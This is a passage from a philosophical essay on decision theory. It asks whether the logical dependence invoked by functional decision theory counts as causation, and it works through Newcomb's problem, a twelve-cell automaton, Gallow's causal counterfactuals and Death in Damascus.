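Lewis had to exclude reasoning back from effects to their causes, because it would make a barometer's fall a cause of the storm. (If the barometer hadn't fallen, the air pressure wouldn't have dropped, so there would have been no storm.) He instead considered the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the agent takes one box. Those worlds match ours until just before her choice, when a tiny violation of our laws of nature makes them diverge. The forecast is made before they diverge, so it is the same in those worlds, and on Lewis's account it does not causally depend on the act.

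The output of the algorithm fails to count as a cause for different reasons. Lewis counted every conditional with an impossible "if" part as trivially true. So if the function could not have returned "two boxes", it is true both that the forecast would have been different if it had and that the forecast would have been the same. Someone could replace that part of Lewis's theory, but the output still wouldn't be an event, because the fact that a function returns a certain value for a certain input has no time or place.

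According to Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward requires the intervention to override whatever normally determines X, to affect Y only through X, and to have no other connection with Y's causes. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin when the agent is about to choose and moves the agent's hand according to the result. An ordinary predictor's forecast won't depend on the result, so the act doesn't cause the forecast.

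The output does much better here, because it shows the patterns that interventionists look for in a cause. In FDT's graph, setting the output changes the forecast, but tampering with the forecast doesn't change the output. Once someone knows the output, the act gives her no further information about the forecast. However, there is no possible intervention on the output. Woodward allows interventions that nobody could carry out, such as moving the moon to see how the tides change, but nothing could make a function return a value that it doesn't return. He discusses a similar case in physics, where the stability of planetary orbits depends on how many dimensions space has. Physicists can work out what would happen with a different number, and he accepts the result as an explanation, but he doesn't treat it as causal, because it's hard to make sense of intervening on the number of dimensions.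 An interventionist could likewise say that the output makes a difference to the forecast, through logical dependence, without causing it.

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe offer an account closer to physics, in which causal interactions exchange a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. No energy passes from the agent's act to yesterday's forecast, or from one twin to the other, and an algorithm's output has no energy to pass on. Ordinary physical processes run from the predictor's study of the agent to the forecast, but they don't start from the output. This verdict is the clearest of the three, but it should trouble one-boxers least, because "cause" can't have that sense in CDT. A gardener who neglects his plants transfers nothing to them, yet he should take their deaths into account when he decides whether to water them.

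### The argument that it is not causation

Anyone who denies that logical dependence is causal can draw on these accounts for an argument with four premises:

1. Causes and effects are distinct events.
2. Causes come before their effects.
3. Causal connections are contingent, meaning that they could have failed to hold.
4. Causation runs one way, but each twin's choice depends on the other's in the same sense.

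Logical dependence seems to conflict with all of them.

A one-boxer can grant the premise about distinctness and deny that it helps CDT. Gallow discusses a case from Brian Hedden in which someone can go for a walk or stay at home before a dinner that will end with cake or jello. She cares about the walk and the dessert, and the walk doesn't affect the dessert. Suppose the walk and the cake are worth 2 each and she thinks cake and jello equally likely. Walking is then worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and staying at home (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Her walk doesn't cause itself, but CDT still counts its value, because an outcome in CDT is an act together with a state of the world. So CDT doesn't ignore something merely because it isn't distinct from what the agent does. If the twin's cooperation were part of what she does when her algorithm returns "cooperate", a causal theorist would have to count that too. The causal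 theorist will answer that two hands pressing two buttons in two rooms are clearly distinct events. The hand movements are distinct, but that doesn't settle whether the agent is choosing a hand movement or an output.

On the premise about time, an algorithm's output has no date, so it comes neither before nor after the forecast. Some philosophers also think backward causation is at least coherent. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, adopts a condition from Michael Dummett. An agent can coherently believe that she affects some past state only if she can't find out, before choosing, whether that state obtained. Otherwise she could look first and then do the opposite. Newcomb's original problem meets this condition because box B is opaque. The transparent version doesn't, since an agent who sees the million can still try to take both boxes.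 FDT recommends one-boxing in both versions, but this defence of backward causation covers only the original.

The contingency premise goes back to David Hume, who denied that distinct things have necessary connections. A given function necessarily returns a given value, but this predictor could have failed to compute that function. She might have modelled the wrong person or made a mistake halfway through. So Yudkowsky could attach a probability of error to the arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, and that arrow is as contingent as an ordinary causal one. The node at its start, however, is necessary, whereas an ordinary cause could have failed to occur.

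The twins' choices are symmetric because arrows run from one computation to both. Those arrows point only one way, as they do with the calculators, where breaking a screen doesn't change the sum. But this reply helps the agent only if she chooses the computation's output. If she chooses just the movement of her own hand, then her movement and her twin's are joint effects of one source, like the barometer's fall and the storm. Joint effects are the standard example of correlation without causation, so a causal theorist will say this was her point all along, that the twins' movements are correlated but neither causes the other.

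### Kinds of dependence that resemble causation

Even if logical dependence isn't causation, it might still matter to a decision, because people already act on dependence that isn't causal. In 1974 Jaegwon Kim pointed out that when Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. This happened at the moment he died, wherever she was, and nothing had to travel to her from the prison. If Socrates hadn't died then, she wouldn't have become a widow then. Kim argued that this dependence is real but that the death did not *cause* the widowhood. Still, anyone who cared about Xanthippe should have taken this dependence into account when deciding whether to hand Socrates the hemlock.

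A causal theorist can easily accept this. Xanthippe's widowhood follows from an event that the jailer physically causes, so it counts as part of that event's outcome. The agent's act has no comparable connection to yesterday's forecast. Kim's example shows that a consequence can be part of an outcome without being a causal effect, but a one-boxer needs more than that.

Metaphysicians have since studied a broader relation called grounding, which holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another. For instance, the set containing only Socrates exists in virtue of Socrates's existing, and not the other way round. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that grounding is similar enough to causation to be modeled with the same formal tools, including the equations used with Pearl's graphs. Alastair Wilson goes further, arguing that grounding *is* a type of causation, one that works through metaphysical principles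 rather than laws of nature. If Wilson is right, a relation can be causal even if it holds necessarily and takes no time.

Grounding would help the defender of logical dependence only if the output grounded the forecast, and that direction looks wrong. Most people who write about grounding would say that a machine counts as having returned "one box" in virtue of its physical states, so the computational description depends on the physical facts. FDT's arrow instead runs from an abstract computation to physical events. Schaffer and Wilson therefore provide a good precedent for using causal graphs where nothing physical passes between the variables, but not for this particular arrow.

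Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley come closer. They try to explain how a mathematical fact can make a difference to a physical one, and one of their examples is the North American cicada. Some cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. Biologists have suggested that these periods evolved because they are prime, which makes a brood coincide less often with predators that have shorter cycles. Baron and his colleagues ask what would have happened if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6. They change multiplication so that 2 × 6 = 13, change as little else in arithmetic as they can, and keep the link between arithmetic and the length of cicadas' lives. A 13-year cycle then loses its advantage, so the cicadas would not have evolved it.

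This dependence runs from mathematics to the physical world, as FDT's does, and Baron and his colleagues model it with the same kind of equations. They offer the dependence as an explanation, much as Woodward did with the orbits, and don't claim that 13's being prime causes anything. A follower of FDT also needs to claim that an agent can settle a mathematical fact by deliberating. Nothing in the cicada case supports that, because cicadas don't decide whether 13 is prime.

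### Price's view that causes are what a rational agent acts on

One can also start with rational action and use it to say what causation is, as Price does by analogy with chance. Suppose a coin is fair, and a free bet on heads pays $100 while a free bet on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. But a seer whom the agent has good reason to trust tells her that when she bets on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis thought that someone with direct information about the outcome of a chance process should follow that information instead of the chances.

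In a variant of the case, the agent may also decline to bet. The seer has told her only what tends to happen *if* she bets, so to use the information she must treat her own act as evidence. Lewis's decision theory does not allow this, and it seems to recommend betting on heads. Price finds it implausible that adding an option nobody would want would reverse the right bet. Lewis had noticed that such cases were troublesome and set them aside as extraordinary, but Price replies that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too.

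He proposes to tie causation to evidence as Lewis tied chance to belief. On his proposal, B causally depends on A if and only if an expert agent, using EDT to decide whether to bring about A, would give B a different probability conditional on A than she otherwise would. If the contents of box B depend evidentially on the agent's choice from her point of view as she deliberates, then they also depend on it causally, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

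One could object that this is circular. An agent should take one box because her choice affects what is in it, and her choice counts as affecting it because a rational agent would take the connection into account. Price can accept this much, because he never meant causation to be the independent support for taking one box. His support is that one-boxers end up richer. When a causal theorist says that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, Price denies it, since on his reading of causal counterfactuals she would have found box B empty. But he has adjusted the counterfactuals to follow the evidence, so his denial can't be a further argument for following the evidence.

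The causal theorist faces a similar circularity. Price cites Terence Horgan's complaint that two-boxers always justify their choice with the same kind of counterfactual, the kind that one-boxers don't think should guide a choice. Lewis himself called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". So circularity gives neither side an advantage, but it means that calling the dependence "causal" can't persuade anyone who wasn't already willing to act on it.

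A more damaging form of the objection concerns Price's expert, who has to ignore the correlation between smoking and a cancer gene. If she ignores it because it isn't causal, the definition relies on the notion of causation that Price set out to explain. He tries to avoid this with two tests. The first is whether the correlation would survive if a random device assigned people their choices. The second is whether it would survive deliberation. Price argues that a deliberating agent can't treat her choice as evidence about anything she could in principle find out beforehand, because she could always choose so as to break the correlation. He says that any correlation that survives deliberation automatically counts as causal. This argument relies on the idea of free choice but doesn't obviously require a prior list of causes, so the definition doesn't seem to be viciously circular.

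Logical dependence raises a different problem, because the tests give conflicting results. While one twin deliberates, she can't know what the other will choose, but she can expect their choices to match, so the match is causal by the test of deliberation. But if a coin assigns her choice while her twin deliberates as before, she can no longer expect a match. Price treats a random choice as a special case of deliberation, so that any correlation that survives one will survive the other. That holds for a seer who sees the choice however it comes about, but not for a predictor who works through the agent's reasoning. Price acknowledges that realistic predictors would fail dismally at forecasting random choices, and he groups semi-realistic versions of Newcomb's problem with the smoking cases, where his theory agrees with traditional CDT. His view seems the most promising way to count logical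 dependence as causation, but it supports one-boxing mainly when the predictor is a seer.

### Whether the label matters to causal decision theory

Hedden has argued that CDT differs from, and is worse than, a theory that evaluates each act only by what would happen if the agent did it. In one of his examples, the agent wants a window broken, and somebody else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If the agent throws too, her rock will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the window to break, so the advice to do whatever causes good results seems to favour throwing. But the window will break even if she doesn't throw, so she would gain nothing for her effort.

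Hedden accepts that she should not throw according to every existing version of CDT, but objects that these versions abandon the idea that was supposed to motivate them. Gallow replies that Hedden has misidentified that idea. Her throw would be a token cause of the breaking, meaning an event that actually produced it, and she would owe the owner a new window. But *whether* she throws has no influence on *whether* the window breaks. Token causation matters for praise and blame, but CDT is about influence, which matters for control.

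Gallow reads all the founders of CDT as either stating it with counterfactuals or accepting a version that did. They disagreed about how definite the facts are about what would happen. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assumed that each act would have a definite outcome. Lewis and Skyrms assumed only that each outcome would have a definite chance, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed that even the chances might be indefinite. Hedden says he disagrees with Joyce only about the name. Gallow seems right that these theories form one family. If so, the word "causal" only specifies which counterfactuals to use.

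Lewis and Joyce deliberately stated CDT so that people with different analyses of causal influence could share it, so the label "causal" does little to rule out logical dependence. Suppose a one-boxer puts two hypotheses into Lewis's formula. On the first, which she thinks 99% likely, the forecast would match whichever choice she made. On the second, it would be wrong whichever choice she made. One box is then worth $990,000 and two boxes $11,000, as under FDT, and the calculation still follows Lewis's rule of weighting each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. A causal theorist will object that neither hypothesis describes *causal* dependence. That is correct on Lewis's account and on Woodward's, but the causal theorist still has to explain why an agent should consider only hypotheses on which the contents of the box stay the same whatever the agent chooses.

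Gallow says that if someone persuaded him that the laws of nature would have been different had he chosen differently, with the conditional read causally, he would conclude that his choice influences the laws. That reading, by definition, holds fixed whatever a choice doesn't influence. The same reasoning applies to the forecast. A causal theorist who came to think that the forecast should vary with the choice could keep CDT and say that she had been wrong about what the choice influences. Whether to call logical dependence "causal" then follows from a decision about what to hold fixed, so it can't be a reason for that decision.

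### Controlling what a distant copy writes

Gallow equates having control over something with influencing it by one's choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks an agent can control things she has no causal influence over. He imagines a deterministic program that wants only money for itself, and an exact copy of it that is too far away for any signal to travel between them before they choose. Both get the same inputs and the same choice between sending the other a million dollars and keeping a thousand. Carlsmith thinks keeping the thousand would be crazy, since whatever one does, the other will do too.

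Suppose the agent also wants certain words to appear on her copy's whiteboard. She only has to write them on her own board, and when the two meet afterwards, the copy's board will have the same words, whichever ones she chose. Even if someone offers her ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she will fail. Carlsmith concludes that she controls what the copy writes.

A causal theorist agrees that the boards will match, but can say that the agent merely learns what is on the distant board by looking at her own. Calling this control means giving up some of what the word usually implies. A car turns with its steering wheel, whether the driver or a passenger turns the wheel. But if a stranger moved the agent's hand to write, the distant board would not change. The boards might also not match if she wrote down the result of a coin toss that wasn't part of the shared program. So the movement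 of her marker doesn't control the distant board. Any control she has comes from the program's output, and she has it only while the program determines what she writes.

The copy also controls her board in the same sense that she controls his. Carlsmith accepts this. He first calls the copy her puppet, then says she is equally the copy's puppet, and finally says that neither is a puppet. Their control can't conflict, because they can't try to produce different results.

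Carlsmith supports cooperation by arguing that mismatched choices are impossible and so don't belong among the options. But the same reasoning would exclude one of the two *matching* outcomes, since only one is possible once the program and its inputs are in place. He therefore relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even when earlier facts determine what they do, to explain how an agent can choose between options when her program already settles which she will take. Causal theorists often rely on the same view for ordinary choices, so this isn't a particular weakness of his position. It does narrow what "control" can mean here, though. While the agent deliberates, she may treat her program's output as open, and she must then treat everything that computes the same output as open too.

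In notes he sent to Carlsmith, Nate Soares argues that the case seems magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" to mean a single body. If the same person is running in two places, her action happens in both, and there is no further fact about which one is really her. Each instance has only ordinary physical effects, and she therefore can't control anything that came before her earliest instance.

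Few predictors simulate a whole person. A predictor might know that someone will take a single box but have no idea what she would draw on a whiteboard. Soares says that in such a case the part of her that makes the decision controls the forecast, rather than the person as a whole. He compares this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and places a bet based on the answer. The other later tests whether 1331 is prime and repeats that division as one of the steps. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. Similarly, when two players work through the same simple reasoning about a game, the reasoning controls them both, and neither player controls the other.

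Carlsmith asked whether he doesn't control the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that in his own case the algorithm controls him, since he can't make a rule for maximising utility select the worse option. He allowed that it may be different for someone still torn between decision theories, whose choice will depend on much more of her personality and on whichever arguments she heard last. A predictor who reproduced all of that would have run something much closer to the whole person, and Soares has little objection to saying that she herself determines the output.

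## Deterministic worlds, where physical effects also follow by logic

Logical dependence and physical influence are harder to separate if the laws of nature are deterministic. A complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, then logically entails everything that happens later. A dropped glass breaks because it hits the floor, but its breaking also follows from the earlier state of the world and the laws, much as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048. The physical effects of an act are then logical consequences too. Anyone who wants to contrast the two, for example by accepting physical influence but doubting that logical dependence matters, has to say which logical consequences count as physical.

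### A world of twelve cells

A cellular automaton is a deterministic world small enough to write out in full. It consists of cells that all update at once, by the same rule, at each tick of a clock. The one described here is an invented illustration. Twelve cells form a ring, so cell 12 is next to cell 1, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours' values, which means that it becomes 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Its own old value makes no difference. The ring starts like this:

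1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0

Cells 2 and 8 are twins. Each holds a 0 between two 1s, the neighbourhood (1, 0, 1), so the rule sets both to 0. They are six cells apart, and a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours at each tick, so neither twin can affect the other's update.

Now suppose that cell 2 had become 1. A physical intervention sets that one cell in the second row to 1 and applies the rule normally everywhere else. A logical intervention supposes that the rule returns 1 on (1, 0, 1), wherever that neighbourhood occurs.

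| | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Cell 2 set to 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Rule returns 1 on (1, 0, 1) | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

The physical intervention leaves the twin at 0. Its effects spread one cell per tick, so they could not reach cell 8 for another six ticks. The logical intervention changes both twins at once. It also affects later rows, because the new second row contains (1, 0, 1) six times and the rule now returns 1 each time. Setting both twins to 1 by hand would give the same second row, but the third row would then be all zeros. A logical intervention is therefore more than a set of simultaneous physical interventions.

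Both suppositions contradict the facts, since the first row and the actual rule entail that cell 2 becomes 0. But only the logical intervention depends on how we describe the rule. If we write the rule as a table with one line for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, we can change the output for (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) will still give 0. If we instead write it as "take the XOR of the two outer cells", the output for both neighbourhoods is the XOR of 1 and 1, so supposing that this operation returns 1 changes both outputs.

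The table and the formula agree about everything that actually happens in any ring. They happen to agree about this ring under the logical intervention too, because (1, 1, 1) never occurs there. But suppose a second ring contains three 1s in a row. The middle one would become 0 if we changed the table and 1 if we changed the formula, and we couldn't determine which is right by observing the cells. The physical intervention doesn't have this problem, because setting cell 2 to 1 has the same results under either description.

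### Deriving causal structure from logic

If physical effects are logical consequences, perhaps causal structure is just what logical reasoning looks like when applied to a world such as the ring. In discussion with readers, Yudkowsky called causal relations a special case of logical relations, but he also treated causality as a primitive that he had not reduced to anything simpler. One can object that causality needn't be primitive, because if the world is a mathematical object, reasoning about it under logical uncertainty may already produce the pattern that a causal graph describes.

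The ring shows how this could work. Suppose someone knows the rule but not the first row. She begins by giving equal probability to every way of filling in the whole grid, with all its rows, and pays no attention to time. Then she conditions on the rule's having held throughout, which rules out every grid that breaks it. That leaves 4,096 grids, one for each possible first row. Her probabilities for the first two rows now factor as

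P(first row) × the product, over all twelve cells, of P(cell's new value | its two neighbours' old values).

Once she knows the old values of cells 1 and 3, the other cells in the first row give her no more information about the new value of cell 2. This independence is the Markov condition again, and it matches a graph with arrows from each cell to its two neighbours in the next row, even though she did not have to assume any arrows.

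This would explain why the same kind of graph suits both physical processes and the two calculators. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

But probabilities often don't determine the direction of the arrows. Suppose that *a* is the result of a fair coin toss, *b* matches *a* 90% of the time, and *c* matches *b* 90% of the time. The chance that all three are heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. If we instead start with *c* and let it influence *b*, which influences *a*, all eight combinations of heads and tails have the same probabilities as before. Yet setting *b* by hand would affect only *c* in the first model and only *a* in the second.

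An experimenter could settle the direction of causation by changing *b* from outside the grid. Someone who wants to derive causation from logic can include the experimenter's equipment in the grid and condition on its settings. Intervening from outside, however, is possible only when the model covers part of the world. If it covers everything, every event follows from the first row and the rule. Talking about setting a variable becomes useful again only when we divide the world into agents and their surroundings.

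Yudkowsky kept causality because the universe seems to be built from causal relations and not from logical relations of every kind. It has no time machines, for instance. But this doesn't show that a decision theory needs a special place for causation. The universe also has three dimensions of space, and nobody builds that number into a theory of choice. The derivation makes it plausible that physical arrows are a subset of the logical ones, but it doesn't explain what changes when an agent supposes that she acts differently.

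### Either the laws or the past

The physical intervention on cell 2 broke the rule at one place. For cell 2 to become 1 without breaking the rule, the first row would have to be different, and more than one first row would work. If cell 3 had started as 0, cell 2 would have become 1, cell 4 would have become 0, and the twin would have been unaffected. If cells 3, 5 and 7 had all started with the opposite values, cells 2 and 8 would both have become 1 and nothing else in the second row would have changed. So whether the twin changes depends on which past we imagine. No first row leads to a second row in which only cell 2 is different, because each odd-numbered cell feeds two even-numbered ones, so the number of even-numbered cells that change is always even.

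The same difficulty arises for human choices in a deterministic universe. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents it as a conflict between four claims:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
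4. If two things would both have been the case, then so would anything that they jointly entail.

Each of these claims sounds right, but they can't all be true. The laws and the initial conditions together entail everything that actually happens. If both would have been the same, then by the fourth claim everything else would have been too, including your choice, which contradicts the third.

Lewis gives up the first claim, since he supposes a tiny violation of our laws, which philosophers call a "miracle", just before the choice. Cian Dorr gives up the second and says that the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Giving up the third would mean that nothing depends on what anyone does, so CDT would rank every option equally.

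This matters to CDT because it weights outcomes by what would happen if the agent acted in each way. Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT, turned the difficulty into a pair of bets. In Gallow's adaptation, an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. She must choose one of two bets:

| | Nothing ever breaks a law | Something breaks a law |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
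| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet *a*. But suppose she follows CDT and accepts Lewis's view of what would have happened. If she is in fact going to take *a*, she will get $10, but had she taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and she would have got $11. If she is in fact going to take *b*, she will get $1, but had she taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and she would have got nothing. Either way, CDT ranks *b* higher by $1, so she takes *b* and gets $1, even though she was certain that *a* pays $10.

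Dorr's view avoids the problem with this bet but not with the other one, which has the same payoffs. There, the agent is certain that the universe began in some state *c*. Bet *a* pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't, while bet *b* pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. On Dorr's view, the universe would have begun differently if she had chosen the other option, so CDT again recommends *b*.

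Some of CDT's defenders question the bets. Joyce has suggested that they don't present genuine decisions, and Dorr has suggested that they are too far from ordinary life for our judgements about them to be reliable. Dorr also points out that CDT's recommendation depends on how the initial state is described. If the bet is on whether the universe began "as it actually began", then *a* must pay $10, and CDT recommends it. Others, including Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson, have proposed changes to CDT.

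It's hard to imagine how anyone would settle a bet on the first moment of the universe, but the bets don't need a predictor, a twin or any claim about algorithms. They raise a problem only for the physical side of the distinction, where the causal theorist has to say what stays fixed.

### Gallow's attempt to keep both fixed

Gallow thinks CDT should recommend bet *a* both times, and gets this result by giving up the fourth claim. His theory uses causal models like Pearl's. For the bet on the laws, the model has one variable for which bet the agent takes, one for whether there is a miracle, and one for her winnings, which depend on the other two. To find out what would have happened if she had taken *b*, we change the first variable and leave the second alone. There is still no miracle, so she wins $1. The model for the bet on the past works the same way.

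Anyone can draw a model without an arrow from the choice to the laws, so Gallow has to show that these models are correct. He requires the variables to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. The equation for the winnings must also hold in all nearby possible worlds where the other variables take different values. The variables that determine the winnings must not influence one another.

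The last condition looks difficult to meet because, on Lewis's view, the agent's choice seems to influence whether there is a miracle. The nearest worlds where she takes *b* contain a miracle, while the actual world, where she takes *a*, doesn't. Gallow responds by considering several nearby worlds for *each* bet. The agent could have taken *a* in a slightly different way, which on Lewis's view would also have needed a miracle. So some of the worlds where she takes *a* contain a miracle and one doesn't. Knowing her choice therefore doesn't settle whether there is a miracle, and Gallow concludes that her choice doesn't influence it. If we use Dorr's nearby worlds instead, none contains a miracle whichever bet she takes, so again her choice doesn't influence whether there is one.

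Gallow uses a historical example to defend looking at several worlds. If Jesus had never been born, there would have been no Catholic Church and no Defenestration of Prague. But his birth didn't by itself *determine* the Defenestration, because a slightly different birth could have led to a very different history. We can see this only by considering other ways he might have been born.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, is not convinced by this step. If nearness means similarity at the time of the choice, the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle is to it. So Gallow must be using a technical notion of nearness, and Schwarz would like an independent reason to adopt it.

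A harder problem arises when the agent considers the laws and the past together. In Gallow's theory, one correct model includes the agent's choice and the laws, and another includes her choice and the past. No model can include all three, because the variables would not be distinct if the laws and the universe's initial state *c* together entailed that she takes the bet she actually takes. The theory therefore implies that if she had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and that if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same, but it doesn't imply that *both* would have been true together.

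Suppose bet *a* pays $10 if the laws hold and the universe began in state *c*, and nothing otherwise, while bet *b* pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. The agent is certain that both are true. Gallow says it is unclear what she should do, because it is unclear whether the combination is outside her control. He borrows an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson to show that it might be within her control. Someone has a coin that she could flip but doesn't. She can't ensure that it lands heads or ensure that it lands tails, yet she controls whether it lands neither, since she can flip it. Gallow adds that the case is not a problem for CDT, because once we know which counterfactual is true, CDT will recommend whichever bet is objectively better.

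Schwarz replies with a set of deals. One pays $1 if the laws hold and costs $1 if they don't. Another does the same for the initial state. Gallow's theory tells the agent to accept each of them. Now someone offers her a single deal that combines the two payoffs. How could it be unclear whether to accept that? (Schwarz gives the combined payoffs as $2, $1 and $0, which would fit deals that cost nothing when they fail. With the deals as he states them, the figures should be $2, $0 and −$2, but his argument works either way.)

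In a comment on the post, Gallow called this a nice argument but remained undecided. He answered that a bet on a combination can be bad even when the separate bets are fine. It might be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that wins $1 if a flipped coin doesn't land heads, or the same for a bet that it doesn't land tails, but nobody should bet that it will land on neither. That is true, but it doesn't seem to answer Schwarz, whose last deal adds up two payoffs rather than winning only if both things are true. The matching deal with the coin would cost $1 and pay $1 however the coin landed, which is no worse than the two bets it is made from.

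Schwarz also found a case in which Gallow's published conditions give a plainly wrong answer. Suppose the laws contain a number that is actually 1 but could have been 0. The agent declines a bet that some well-known event never happened. If the number had been 0 and the initial state had been the same, the event would not have happened and she would have taken the bet. If the model has a variable for whether laws of this general form hold, but none for the number itself, every combination of values is possible. The model then passes Gallow's tests, and it implies that if she had taken the bet, the event would never have happened and she would have won. Gallow agreed that his paper had simplified too much. An earlier version of his theory also required a model to pass the tests in the other worlds that it describes, and he thinks this requirement excludes the case. Schwarz finds the requirement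 strange, since a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure from ours.

Gallow hopes that someone will develop models that can include the choice, the laws and the past together. Schwarz points out that success might be unwelcome, because supposing a different choice in such a model must change the past, break a law, or produce a logically impossible combination. The first two are positions Gallow set out to avoid.

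The third is close to what FDT already requires, so a causal theorist who objects that FDT relies on impossible suppositions may need some of her own. But her theory runs into difficulty less often. In ordinary decisions, it makes no practical difference whether we imagine a tiny miracle or a slightly altered past, because the glass falls and breaks either way. The choice matters only when something of value depends directly on the laws or the distant past. FDT faces the question of how far an altered output reaches whenever a predictor is less than a perfect copy.

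### Death in Damascus

In Ahmed's bets, a follower of CDT makes the mistake of imagining that the laws or the past would have been different. In a better-known case, she seems to make the opposite mistake of holding too much fixed.

A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper made this story well known among decision theorists. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the world is deterministic, and Death perfectly predicts people's movements by observing the world in detail at an earlier time. He writes his predictions in an appointment book and goes to the places listed there. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, fleeing costs her $1,000, and she knows all of this.

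| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Fiona, who follows FDT, stays. If her function returned "flee", the book would list Aleppo, so she would die there after wasting $1,000.

A follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Let *q* be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so fleeing is better if *q* is above 0.5005 and staying is better if it is below. But she knows that Death will be wherever she goes. As she becomes more confident that she will stay, *q* rises and she starts to prefer fleeing, and the reverse happens as she becomes more confident that she will flee. Gibbard and Harper accepted this and called the case unstable, since any reason to think that she will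 go to one city is a reason to go to the other.

She could deliberate until Death arrives, or give up at some point and act on whatever she then believes. Joyce describes a more orderly procedure, in which she adjusts her beliefs until neither option looks better, which happens when she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying. She then lets a process she can't predict choose between the cities with those odds. Death can predict that process, so she still dies.

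Now someone offers her, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of surviving. Ahmed devised the original version of this offer, and Schwarz's *Dicing with death* explains why CDT seems to advise against buying the coin. Someone who is completely undecided already thinks she would have a 50% chance of surviving whether she stayed or fled, so the coin seems to add nothing.

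The figures in Yudkowsky and Soares's version confirm this. By the causal calculation, tossing the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, less the $1 fee, which is $499,499 whatever *q* is. The better of the two plain options is always worth at least $499,500, and exactly that at Joyce's balance point. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 instead of $499,500 because they count the $1,000 as a gain from staying, not a cost of fleeing.) So she declines the coin and dies. Yet if asked to bet on her own survival, she would give herself no chance without the coin and an even chance with it.

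### Imagining that a perfect predictor fails

Yudkowsky and Soares trace this result to the hypothetical situations that a CDT agent considers. After taking both boxes from a Newcomb predictor who is never wrong, she thinks that taking one would have left her with nothing, so she imagines a situation in which the predictor made a mistake. In Damascus, the agent believes that Death foresees everything she does, but she weighs her options as if Death had foreseen everything except this last decision.

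The causal theorist can reply, as she did to the comparison with a broken calculator, that she imagines the mistake only to isolate what the act contributes. We did something similar in the ring when we set cell 2 to 1 and left the rest of the second row alone. No first row could have led to the resulting second row, but we could still see what cell 2 affects. And if impossible hypotheticals were enough to reject a theory, we would have reason to reject FDT too.

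That reply seems right as far as it goes, but the predictor's perfection isn't essential. If Death is right only 99% of the time, a follower of CDT can imagine him making a mistake without imagining anything impossible. But her calculation still uses only *q*, so she still turns down the coin, although it would raise her chance of surviving from 1% to 50%. She does so badly because she ignores a correlation that she fully believes in.

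A causal theorist can also defend turning down the coin. Wherever Death is, one of the plain options would certainly save the agent, while the coin would save her only half the time. On this view, paying for the coin means paying to give up a chance of doing the best thing. But she knows that whichever city she picks herself will be the wrong one, and only the coin gives her a chance of surviving. It is hard to defend refusing the coin for the sake of an option she is sure she won't take when it would save her. This is a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where the causal theorist can say that the predictor had already decided to reward irrational people. Death offers no such reward, and the coin is available to everyone.

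None of this shows that the correlation has to be logical. A follower of EDT also pays for the coin, because she expects to survive half the time if she tosses it and never if she doesn't. For Fiona to reach the same answer, the entry in the book must depend on the output of her function. But Death made that entry by observing the physical state of the world and calculating what would happen next. He may have used only the positions of atoms, without ever thinking of her as running an algorithm.

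## Deciding which physical systems run the agent's algorithm

In FDT's graph, a logical arrow points to a physical system because that system computes the agent's function, or something closely tied to it. Death's appointment book, for example, depends on Fiona's function only if Death, in working out where her atoms will go, has also worked out what her function returns. An agent who follows FDT therefore has to know what the systems around her compute before she can draw the graph. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and an algorithm it runs *implementation*, and they disagree about whether there are objective facts about it.

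### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

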